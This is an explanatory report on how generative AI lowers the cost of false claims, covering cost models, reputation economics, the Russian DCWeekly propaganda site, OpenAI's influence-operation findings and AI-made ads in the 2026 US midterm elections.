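# AI-made false claims, paid online speech and the role of reputation

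## Why cheap fabrication matters for paid speech and reputation

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a written request. It came into general use after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The software has made convincing fakes cheaper to produce. Someone with no training in film editing or voice acting can now make a plausible video of an event that never happened, quickly and for very little money. Propaganda, fraud and defamation are far older than the software, and most people who use it deceive nobody. Cheaper fakes matter most where someone is paying for the speech, and where listeners have little to go on except the speaker's record.

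Misinformation is any false or misleading claim, including honest mistakes. Disinformation is misinformation that people spread knowing it to be false. An influence operation is an organised attempt to shift public opinion while hiding who is behind it. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered video, audio or imagery that shows a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Paid speech is public speech that someone receives money to make or spread, whether or not anyone discloses the payment. Much of it is lawful and true, such as an advertisement for a sound product.

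A speaker's reputation is what other people expect of them based on their past conduct. A correction is a statement that a claim people have already seen is false. A warning appears before or alongside the item. Provenance is the record of where a piece of media came from and how people have changed it.

### Four costs of a false claim

Generative AI directly lowers the cost of making a false claim. It has a weaker and less certain effect on how hard the claim is to spread or answer, and on what the speaker risks by lying. The people the claim harms, or journalists and officials, have to answer it, and a speaker whose lie comes to light may lose customers, an account or a court case.

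*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023), from Georgetown University, gives the best early estimate of the cost of producing text. It uses wages and output quotas from press reports on Russian propaganda offices, where staff earned roughly $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour. A human-written post therefore cost about $0.44 on average, while a language model could produce one for $0.0006 to $0.024.

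Musser expected most operators to have a person review the model's drafts, which reduces the saving. If a reviewer can prompt for and check posts four times as fast as a writer can compose them, the model breaks even when a quarter of its drafts are usable. With a highly reliable model, the saving reached about 70 percent, and most of the remaining cost was wages. Models have become much more reliable since 2023, so operators now need less of a reviewer's time.

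Still, 44 cents was never much of a barrier. Costs have fallen more for video, imitation voices and graphic design, which used to require specialists. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) describes a "cost collapse" in which prompts, templates and ready-made services replace those specialists' skills, and a deceiver can try versions until one looks right to the intended audience.

Spreading a claim can cost much more than generating it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports both costs for political chatbots that argued for a policy. Running the model cost about $0.05 per conversation. To find people willing to talk, the researchers spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements and got 55 conversations. This brought the full cost to $3.68 per conversation, of which the AI accounted for little more than 1 percent.

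Chen and colleagues also estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for ordinary campaign video, but that comparison depends heavily on their assumptions. They credited the chatbots with the whole effect measured in surveys, and the video advertisements with only 1 percent of theirs, the lowest figure that any of 12 experts had suggested. At the experts' median of 14 percent, the advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared newer models with real campaign advertisements and offers evidence that AI can be a powerful alternative to them. A more persuasive model makes each conversation worth more to whoever pays for it, but someone still has to find the audience.

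The main argument that alarm has run ahead of the evidence is that people are hard to reach and persuade. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argued that AI's predicted effects on the 2024 elections did not occur and that older sources of influence overshadowed it. They cited a field experiment that exposed about 1.7 million persuadable voters to an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. The argument is strongest for mass persuasion in national elections and weaker where a liar needs to convince only a few people or ruin one person's reputation.

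Answering a false claim is still slow because, although AI can draft a rebuttal in seconds, somebody has to find the original footage or call the witness. Many people also keep relying on a claim after they learn that it is false. AI may make liars slightly harder to catch, too. Investigators often spot an influence operation because its accounts repeatedly post the same wording, and Musser notes that language models are less likely to repeat themselves in this way.

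### When a lie pays

A simple condition ties these costs together. Let g be what the speaker gains from the claim, c the cost of making it and d the cost of distributing it. Let p be the chance of exposure and L the loss that exposure brings. For a speaker who cares only about the average outcome, a false claim pays when

g > c + d + (p × L)

The calculation leaves out the burden of answering the claim because the liar does not bear it. A lie can therefore be worth telling even when it does far more damage than it earns. Answers affect the liar only indirectly, by reducing g when they are fast and convincing and raising p when they are well documented.

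The figures below are invented. They assume a gain of 1,000 and a 0.3 chance of exposure.

| Speaker | c | d | L | p × L | Total cost | Does the lie pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest reputation, before AI | 600 | 100 | 2,000 | 600 | 1,300 | No |
| Modest reputation, with AI | 5 | 100 | 2,000 | 600 | 705 | Yes |
| Established outlet, with AI | 5 | 100 | 50,000 | 15,000 | 15,105 | No |
| Disposable account, with AI | 5 | 100 | about 0 | about 0 | about 105 | Yes |

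Rearranging the condition gives the smallest loss that deters the lie, (g − c − d) / p. This threshold is 1,000 when fabrication costs 600 and about 2,983 when it costs 5. On these numbers, cheap fabrication changes the decision only for speakers whose reputations are worth between those two amounts. The established outlet still has good reason not to lie. The owner of the disposable account, which costs little to buy, could already make a profit of 300 by lying, because the total cost was 700. AI raises that profit to 895 and makes it easy to lie repeatedly, so the likely result is more lies from people who were already willing to tell them.

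The gain can be political as well as financial. In *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, Allcott and Gentzkow (2017) found two main motives, money and ideology, among people who produced invented news stories about that year's US presidential race. Teenagers in the Macedonian town of Veles wrote stories favouring both candidates and earned tens of thousands of dollars from advertising. A Romanian man who ran one of the most successful sites said he had started it mainly to help Donald Trump. For an ideologue or a government, g may be large and hard for an outsider to estimate, so a rise in costs that would deter a teenager in Veles may not deter them.

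With paid speech, the person who gains from a lie may not be the one who risks a reputation. Suppose a sponsor secretly hires a commentator who has 2,000 to lose and a 0.3 chance of exposure. The commentator should want a fee of more than 600 to repeat a lie, and the sponsor counts that fee as part of d. The sponsor's own expected loss of reputation stays close to zero as long as the payment stays secret, even if the claim is exposed as false and the commentator's reputation suffers.

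### Why reputation can keep a speaker honest

A reader who cannot check a news story is in much the same position as someone buying a used car. The economist George Akerlof analysed the used-car market in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Sellers know whether their cars are good and buyers do not, so good cars and bad ones ("lemons") sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them. The average car on offer gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

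In Akerlof's starker numerical version, car quality runs evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, while a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold. Suppose the price is 1. Only owners of cars worth less than 1 to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5. Buyers value that at 0.75, so they won't pay 1. The same happens at any other price, so no car is sold.

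Akerlof concluded from this that "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market." The harm includes both what cheated buyers lose and the honest trade that never takes place. Allcott and Gentzkow describe a similar effect in news. When readers struggle to tell invented stories from real reporting, they grow more sceptical of legitimate outlets too, and those outlets have less reason to spend money on accuracy. A guilty person can exploit the same confusion by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend.

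Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) considered the hardest case, where no court enforces promises and managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. They found that a firm keeps its word only if the future income it would lose by cheating is worth more today than the one-time profit from it.

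Informed customers are therefore not enough to deter fraud, because a firm that earns no more than it could elsewhere has nothing to lose by cheating, even if every buyer hears of it at once. Customers must pay more than the competitive price, a premium that Klein and Leffler liken to "protection money". If a hypothetical newspaper earns 2,500 a year more than its staff and equipment could earn in any other use, that extra income is worth 50,000 today at an interest rate of 5 percent, which is the loss that the established outlet faced in the table. Money that the firm cannot recover, such as spending on a well-known name or an expensive sign, works as a bond that it forfeits if customers leave.

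Reputation deters lying only when the speaker has a lasting identity and future income to lose, and the audience learns of the lie. Online speech often meets none of these conditions. Klein and Leffler assumed that a disgraced firm could not reopen in the same trade under a new name, but the operator of an anonymous account can do so in an afternoon. They also showed that no premium keeps a firm honest if everyone knows the date on which it will close. The firm will cheat in the final period, customers will expect that, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier period. A political group that exists for a single election comes close to this case. So did the sites that Allcott and Gentzkow studied, many of which vanished soon after the vote. Their owners spent nothing on accuracy and did not try to build a reputation.

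The hardest requirement for news to meet is that the audience learns of the lie. A driver eventually finds out that a car is defective, but a reader may never discover that a report from a distant war was false. Allcott and Gentzkow point out that when readers get little such feedback, even rational ones will judge an outlet to be better if its reports match what they already believed. An outlet can then improve its reputation by agreeing with its readers at the expense of accuracy.

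People trust a source less when they recognise that it has shared a false story. In *Why do so few people share fake news?*, Altay, Hacquin and Mercier (2020) showed 1,040 Americans several stories from an invented outlet or acquaintance. One fake story after three real ones lowered trust in the source by 0.98 points on a seven-point scale, while one real story after three fakes raised it by only 0.30. In further experiments, fake stories lowered trust even when they suited the participant's own politics, and most people said they would want payment before sharing one. But the researchers had chosen fakes that people in a pre-test found implausible. A fake story that passes as real does not lower trust in its source until somebody exposes it.

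Fakes that are easy to make may also make a good reputation more valuable. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, ran an experiment with 17,199 readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Half took a quiz on telling AI-made pictures from real ones and got only 28 percent of the answers right. The rest took an easier quiz on where photographs came from. The AI quiz slightly lowered trust in every news source, including the newspaper. Yet the readers who took it visited the newspaper's site 2.5 percent more often over the next three days than the other group, and after five months about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues explain that fakes make a trusted outlet harder to believe but hurt its rivals more, so its relative quality rises. Some 94 percent of the participants already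 subscribed, and light readers barely responded, so the result is better evidence about keeping a reputation than about building one.

Reputation may also need outside support. *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to model a regulator, an AI company and its users. In the model, neither regulation nor market incentives alone could curb misinformation. True information prevailed only when official rewards and penalties, the company's loss of reputation and the users' own incentives together passed certain thresholds.

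The next ten cases test these ideas with real money and audiences. The first four involve people who made or paid for doubtful speech: a Russian propaganda site, US election advertisers, hidden sponsors and the makers of a fake accusation against a Senate candidate. Two sets of experiments then measure how much of a false claim's effect remains after a correction or warning. The last four are attempts to raise p or L by verifying that accounts belong to real people, letting users rate corrections, recording the provenance of media, and making speakers pay for falsehoods through lawsuits or staked money.

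## A Russian propaganda site before and after it adopted AI

DCWeekly.org looked like a small American news outlet, with a professional layout and a steady supply of stories, but its journalists did not exist. In December 2023 the BBC and the Media Forensics Hub, a research group at Clemson University, exposed the site as part of a Russian influence operation. Microsoft later named the operation Storm-1516, according to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO).

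DCWeekly published thousands of ordinary news items as filler to make the site look real. The operation used the site to launder more than a dozen invented stories, most of them about corruption in Ukraine. Laundering a story means placing it on a page that seems independent so that other people will pass it on in good faith. One story claimed that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

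The site's operators began producing that padding with AI less than three months before the exposure. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) used the change to study what a working propagandist gained from AI.

### The switch in September 2023

Until 20 September 2023, every story on DCWeekly was copied from another website. Wack and colleagues traced the originals to a handful of sites, mainly the Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The operators changed little except the name of the outlet. From that date the wording was new, and searching for a phrase from an article found no match. But the facts, quotations and pictures still often matched a story published elsewhere the same day, now usually on Fox News or in Russian state media. One article from the first day ended with a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 language model had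 generated it and that its views were not necessarily those of Fox News.

Other articles contained stray notes from the model that showed what the operators wanted. One note referred to a "cynical tone" towards the US government and NATO, and in another the model explained that the text favoured Republicans and Donald Trump. Some notes rated stories for importance, so the operators were probably using AI to choose stories as well as to rewrite them. Linvill and Warren (2023) had already documented these slips in *Infektion's Evolution* when the site came to light.

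Wack and colleagues had saved a nearly complete record of the site before the exposure, and they analysed the 22,889 articles it posted between April and November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before. It had slowed down sharply in the two months before the switch, which would have inflated the increase, so they compared the AI period with the busier months before the slowdown.

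The range of subjects also seems to have widened. To measure it, the researchers used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to appear together and estimates what share of each article belongs to each group. With 28 topics and shares p₁ to p₂₈, the entropy of an article is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

An article on a single topic scores 0, and one split evenly between two topics scores about 0.69 (using natural logarithms). The average rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it, and it rose for every number of topics the researchers tried, from 4 to 48. But the average only measures how mixed each article is, so a site that ran one single-topic article on each of 28 subjects would still score 0.

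The change in sources is better evidence of breadth. When the operators copied articles, they could use only those that already had the slant they wanted. With a language model, they could add the slant to a mainstream report or translate a Russian one. A separate classifier scored each article from 0 to 1 for whether it mentioned a subject. The average score for guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the average for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. The average for international news also rose, while the average for US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39.

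Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, 17 days after the site adopted AI, and the war that followed would have changed any news site's coverage. Wack and colleagues therefore controlled for how much each article discussed Israel and Ukraine, and still found that coverage of guns and crime had increased.

The attack illustrates the weakness of a before-and-after comparison. The method can show that something changed abruptly on a known date, which rules out slow trends as the explanation, but it can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes the operators made that week. They may have hired people or received more money, and the quiet summer would fit a reorganisation. Comparing DCWeekly with a similar site that kept copying would have helped, but the researchers could compare it only with its own past. They accept that other internal changes may have contributed. They also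 didn't know what the site cost to run.

DCWeekly also shows how little some propagandists were paying for text before AI. Copying an article costs almost nothing, so the model can't have saved the operators much money per article. It let them publish text that was no longer obviously stolen and gave them a wider choice of material to steal.

### Whether the articles still persuaded

Publishing more articles would help DCWeekly less if each one were less convincing. Wack and colleagues took ten of its articles about the war in Ukraine from before it adopted AI and ten from after, and surveyed 880 Americans, each of whom read material from only one period. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the website.

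Agreement was much higher among people who read articles from either period than among people who had not read them. The copied articles raised agreement slightly more, but the difference could be due to chance. Credibility differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results don't prove that the two sets were equally persuasive, but they make a large loss of quality unlikely. The comparison was also fairly hard for the model because practised partisan writers at other outlets had written the older articles.

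An experiment in December 2021, before ChatGPT's release, had suggested the same. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared articles written by GPT-3 with six real ones from covert Iranian and Russian campaigns. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each of the same six subjects, and 8,221 Americans said whether they agreed with each subject's main claim, such as that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians.

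| What participants read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the subject | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with better-written instructions | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, with better instructions and only the best article on each subject | 52.7% |

A little human help was enough to close the gap. The last figure overstates the model's performance, because Goldstein and colleagues picked the best articles using the same survey answers they then reported. The large effects overall also come from favourable conditions. Participants read a whole article because the survey gave it to them, then answered immediately, often about issues they probably had no firm view on.

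Propaganda on social media usually works by repetition, with many accounts posting the same message. Repeated claims tend to seem truer, but identical posts can look like a campaign. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewording the posts helps. They collected identical posts from two real American campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 election was stolen and the other that a secret elite had exploited Covid-19, and had ChatGPT paraphrase them. The paraphrases had 44 percent more varied vocabulary and nearly the same meaning. The researchers then showed 1,200 people either the identical posts, the paraphrases or unrelated posts.

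Neither the paraphrases nor the identical posts significantly raised belief in the false claims. The paraphrases made people think that more of the public accepted the campaign's broad story, while the identical posts had no significant effect on this. But the difference between the two could easily be due to chance, so the experiment gives little reason to think that rewording persuades better than copying. Rewording may avoid putting people off sharing, because they were less willing to share the identical posts than unrelated ones but showed no such reluctance about the paraphrases.

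Republicans who saw the paraphrases did come to believe the exact claims more, relative to Democrats. Dash and colleagues had not planned that comparison, and the result only just reached statistical significance. They also found that software for detecting AI-written text failed to recognise the paraphrases, so the clearest advantage to a propagandist may be avoiding detection.

### What a week of propaganda costs

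The Internet Research Agency, the Russian company whose staff posed as ordinary Americans before the 2016 election, is the usual benchmark for what online propaganda used to require. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) cites figures of 400 staff and almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at the company's height, across 470 pages, accounts and groups.

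Williams and colleagues based the cost of writing on a Chinese content service that charged about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words. At that price, ten articles a day would cost about $4,500 a month. The same volume would cost $0.30 a month with Google's Gemini model, or $9 with Meta's Llama 3 on a rented machine. In the researchers' experiments, people judged text from these two models to be human more often than they did human-written text.

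The table scales those prices to the agency's weekly output and adds Musser's estimate of $0.44 for a short post written by a human. It assumes that costs rise in proportion to volume and that every draft is usable.

| Method | Cost of 1,000 pieces |
|---|---|
| Human writers, full articles | $15,000 |
| Human writers, short posts | $440 |
| Llama 3 on a rented machine, full articles | $30 |
| Gemini, full articles | $1 |

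At the hourly quotas that Musser found, one to five full-time writers could produce 1,000 short posts a week. The agency probably produced more than the 1,000 counted, and some pieces took longer than a short post, but much of the payroll must still have gone to other work, such as building false identities and running accounts. The cost estimates for the models leave out that work, the price of the accounts and the wages of anyone who checks the drafts, so they don't show that a dollar's worth of text can replace 400 people.

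Human-written articles at $15,000 a week cost $780,000 a year. A government can easily afford that, but a small political group usually cannot, so the saving also matters more to small groups.

### A false institute and seven invented journalists

OpenAI's 2026 reports describe how operators divided the work once good models were cheap and familiar. The company can see only how people use its own products, so its reports may understate AI's role.

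OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The institute's website ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that favoured Russia. Users who were very likely in Russia used ChatGPT to write social media posts and comments promoting the site, but OpenAI found that its models had not written the site's articles. Of the 36 articles it sampled, 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. Three years after DCWeekly's switch, these operators had a far better model than GPT-3 but still filled their website with copied articles.

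Copying let them use the reputations of real scholars, which a model could not supply. The site listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, found that it also listed people who had died before the institute existed. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a George Washington University professor whose article the site had reposted, told him that she had no connection with it. The institute rejected the charge that it was not a legitimate think tank, and said that other people's use of its publications did not prove that it cooperated with them.

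The campaign's posts typically drew few views, and the institute's own accounts had few subscribers. The campaign's Telegram channels had about 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, although follower counts don't measure how many people read a post. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of the third of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts.

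OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two campaigns that went further. A Russian campaign worked in Latin America through a fake research platform called the Social Research Center, and an Iranian one offered articles to news outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated them 5 and 4 out of 6, while most campaigns it tracks score 1 or 2.

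AI did little of the Russian campaign's public work. Local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, produced most of the research centre's material. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and AI-made fakes were a minority of the workload. Some of those fakes still got a response. In Bolivia, a fake recording of a water company employee supposedly warning that the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz led the government to issue a denial.

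In their most successful trick, the operators posed as an education authority in Peru and got schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Polish outlet reported on one event, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

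The Iranian campaign used AI more heavily, to polish articles and pitch them to editors. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that nearly 100 articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026 in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. But the articles often drew few comments or reactions, and the campaign's own social media comments got little attention. OpenAI thought the work resembled a commercial firm's, which would make it paid speech with a hidden customer.

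A high rating on this scale means that journalists or officials reacted, not that the operation reached a large audience or changed opinions. The ratings can also be wrong. OpenAI (2025) had placed an earlier operation in the third category, largely because it appeared to have partnerships with British websites, but reconsidered after other researchers showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. In the Russian case, the operators sometimes claimed credit in their internal reports for events they had not caused, so their superiors evidently had trouble measuring influence too.

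### Was production ever the bottleneck?

Simon and Altay's argument about the 2024 elections continued one they had made with Hugo Mercier in 2023, that demand and distribution limit the influence of false claims more than supply does. *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* similarly argues that AI gives bad actors "a cost reduction, not new capabilities" and does not make distribution easier. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, agreed after the company published its first report on influence operations in May 2024. He said that operators without a credible way to put content in front of people will struggle, however much they can generate (Michigan Public, 2024).

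The cases support much of this. DCWeekly had free text before it had AI, and the Burke Institute kept copying text when it could also use AI. The yacht story was one invented story among thousands of routine articles, and it spread because people with audiences repeated it.

Those who think production still matters have several replies, some stronger than others. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, points out that generative AI can raise the quality of foreign influence campaigns as well as their quantity, while accepting that their effect on public opinion remains in question. Better quality can also bring wider distribution, because an editor who accepts an article gives its author a free audience, and editors repeatedly accepted articles from the Iranian campaign. Darren Linvill, a co-author of the DCWeekly study, told NPR that the language read as authentic enough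 for legitimate outlets to publish, and that an Iranian operation would have struggled a lot more with this a few years ago.

AI may also be starting to distribute propaganda. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, spoke of unprecedented speed and scale in both developing and delivering propaganda. A year later, Frenkel, Tan and Volz reported in the *New York Times* article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (2026) that hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had opened fake accounts and filled them with false posts. Their sources, US officials and security researchers, described the campaigns as crude.

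Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, concluded in October that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous systems running influence operations at scale, although the components were advancing rapidly. This is compatible with the *Times* report if the campaigns it described were early and small. Opening an account is only part of distribution, because a new account has no followers.

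Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren question the assumption that propaganda works only if it persuades people. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), they describe a new study of 11 invented stories about Zelenskyy's supposed extravagance, all from the operation that ran DCWeekly. Each story contained a word that people had rarely used about him before, such as "yacht" or "Cartier", so the researchers could count the posts on X about Zelenskyy that included it before and after the story appeared. In the week after its release, a story made up, on average, about 8 percent of all posts about him. That is a large share for an invented story, and politicians may respond to what people seem to be talking about.

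This kind of count includes posts that mock or debunk the story. The researchers also chose stories that were already well documented, which probably favours those that spread. The operation spread them through social media influencers, much as a marketing company would. The study is therefore good evidence that a campaign can succeed without changing minds, but it also suggests that the success came more from distribution than from the low cost of producing text.

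AI may help these operations most after someone exposes them. In the months after the BBC's report, several sites appeared that posed as newspapers from other American cities and used the same methods as DCWeekly, including AI. A new site needs many plausible articles before it looks established, and a language model can supply them quickly, so an exposed operation loses little more than a site's name.

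## AI-made advertising in the 2026 US midterm elections

The operators of DCWeekly hid their identity and budget. American political advertisers generally have to put a name on their ads, and much of their spending is public, so the November 2026 midterms give a clearer view of who pays for AI-made speech. The fullest count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. By 11 October it had found 220 ads made at least partly with AI, with more than $137 million spent on them, compared with less than $50,000 for the 2024 elections, according to Greenwood (2026) in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. Deck (2026) reports a later total of $187 million in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

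### What the count measures

The dollar figures measure what advertisers paid to show the ads on television, streaming services and websites. They exclude production costs. If a campaign used AI for one background shot in an ad and then spent $2 million on airtime, the figures include the whole $2 million.

For *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project found AI-made ads by following news reports about them, searching for ads with an AI disclaimer and looking for AI imagery in the ads it was already tracking. When a coder flagged an ad as likely to contain AI, the team checked it. AdImpact, a company that monitors advertising, estimated the spending on each ad.

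The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) gave a first figure in May of $19.7 million spent on 33 AI-made ads. By early September, the total was almost $80 million for 164 ads. Campaigns spend more as an election approaches, but the search may also have widened, since the May description mentions only deepfakes and the September one includes other AI visuals.

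All these totals are too low, because nobody can reliably spot a cloned voice-over or a chatbot-drafted script. Still, the AI-made ads that people could identify were a small part of the market. AdImpact's *Republicans Hold Aired Spend Advantage in Senate Battlegrounds* projects $11.6 billion for all political advertising, and $187 million is 1.6 percent of that.

Only 27 percent of the 220 ads carried a disclaimer about AI. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers found the ads partly by looking for disclaimers. In September, ads without a disclaimer made up 69 percent of the list but 78 percent of the spending, so average spending on them was higher. Many of them broke no rule, since about 20 states don't require a disclaimer.

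### Why most of the ads were Republican

Republican campaigns and groups paid for 81 percent of the ads in the October count and accounted for 88 percent of the spending, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). Democrats paid for 12 percent of the ads. Republicans' larger overall advertising budget explains only part of the gap. In the seven closest Senate races, they were outspending Democrats by $947 million to $625 million, which gave them 60 percent of the two parties' total, according to *New York Times* figures quoted in Political Wire's *GOP Ad Blitz Targets Senate, Not House* (2026).

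The method could exaggerate the split, because journalists write about conspicuous deepfakes, and a party that used AI less noticeably, for scenery or voices, would be undercounted. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but Republicans clearly spent more. Their spending in the October count was about $121 million, and everyone else's was about $16 million. Even if the researchers missed no Republican ads, Democrats would need more than $100 million of undetected AI-made advertising to draw level. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) also reported in April that Democrats, with few exceptions, were not using AI in ads, and that many of their operatives worried about privacy and their own jobs.

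Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to react neutrally or favourably to AI-made ads because their leaders have backed the technology. President Trump's administration also uses AI imagery in its ordinary communications, which makes the practice look normal.

### From stock footage to invented speeches

An AI-made ad is not necessarily false. Some campaigns use AI to produce the handshakes and street scenes that they would otherwise license from a stock library, which does viewers no harm. Others make cartoons. *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) describes a video by Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, that showed him boxing with Trump. Few people would mistake it for a real fight.

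The hard cases mostly involve James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, who was running against the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, checked several of the ads against what Talarico had said.

| Ad | What AI made | What was untrue |
|---|---|---|
| Republican Senate committee, March | Talarico reading his own social media posts aloud | The reading; the posts were real |
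| Citizens for Sanity, "welcome mat" | Talarico welcoming armed men at the border | The scene, and the meaning of a quotation cut in half |
| Citizens for Sanity, song | Talarico in a dress, singing about changing children's gender | The performance, and the position it gave him |
| Paxton campaign | Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech on God and gender | The scene and the speech |

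The first of these ads looks real and misleads people least about Talarico's views. The song is an obvious joke, but viewers who know that could still conclude that he wants to change the gender of "all your offspring". He had said in an interview that month that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. How realistic an ad looks is therefore a poor guide to how false its message is.

The "welcome mat" ad relied on selective quotation, a much older trick that doesn't require AI. Talarico had said that the border should have a welcome mat "and a lock on the door", and his critics, including Paxton, had often dropped the second half. The Paxton ad comes closest to a plain fabrication, because it attributed an invented speech to a real person. Talarico responded to it with a video in which he said his opponents were "lying about a candidate in this race".

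Another common type of ad falls between caricature and fabrication. Republican advertisers used AI to put opponents beside unpopular Democrats such as Hillary Clinton, according to the *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). An invented photograph of two people together implies as fact that they met, even if they belong to the same party.

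### What it costs to make an ad and to show it

Some people hope generative AI will help candidates without much money. Julie Sweet of the American Association of Political Consultants made this case to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, saying that a small campaign that "doesn't have a $200,000 production budget" still needs plenty of digital ads. AI can remove most of the production cost, but the campaign still has to pay to show voters the ads.

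In 2024 the Biden and Harris campaigns spent more than $140 million on Facebook pages for more than 5 billion impressions, according to IDJC, a research institute at Syracuse University. An impression is one appearance of an ad on a screen, so the price was about $28 per thousand. If B is a campaign's budget, F the cost of making its ad and r the price of one impression, the number of impressions it can buy is

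(B − F) / r

Suppose one campaign has $250,000, another has $10 million, and each makes one ad. These budgets are invented, as is the $1,000 cost used here for an AI-made ad.

| Cost of making the ad | Small campaign's impressions | Large campaign's impressions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 1.8 million | 350 million | 196 to 1 |
| $1,000 | 8.9 million | 357 million | 40 to 1 |

Cheap production helps the small campaign a great deal, because the old fixed cost used up most of its money. But the larger budget is 40 times the smaller one, so cheaper ads can't reduce the large campaign's advantage in impressions below 40 to 1. The example also slightly overstates how much AI narrows the gap, since a large campaign can use the same software to make hundreds of versions of an ad and keep the ones that work.

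Most of the advertisers in the Wesleyan count were not short of money. They spent an average of about $620,000 showing each ad, three times Sweet's production budget. Much of the money in the largest races came from outside groups, meaning organisations other than the candidates' campaigns. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) put spending on the Texas race at $96 million in the two weeks to 11 October, with 77 percent of it from outside groups. Talarico's campaign spent $16.6 million and Paxton's spent $0.7 million. Outside groups also pay more for each television spot, because federal law entitles only candidates to a station's lowest rate shortly before an election.

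The count favours this conclusion because it measures spending and so leaves out videos that nobody pays to promote. AI could let a poor campaign match a rich one only through free sharing. Spencer Pratt, a television personality who ran for mayor of Los Angeles in 2026, got much attention from AI videos, most of them made by people outside his campaign. He still finished behind two Democrats and missed the final round, Washington Monthly (2026) reported. The Citizens for Sanity song also drew millions of views, but the group had spent a six-figure sum on the campaign, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026).

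### Whether the ads moved voters

Before the election, strategists and experts said AI-made ads appeared to be effective (The Express Tribune, 2026). Talarico won even though he was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, and Republicans lost heavily across the country. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology.

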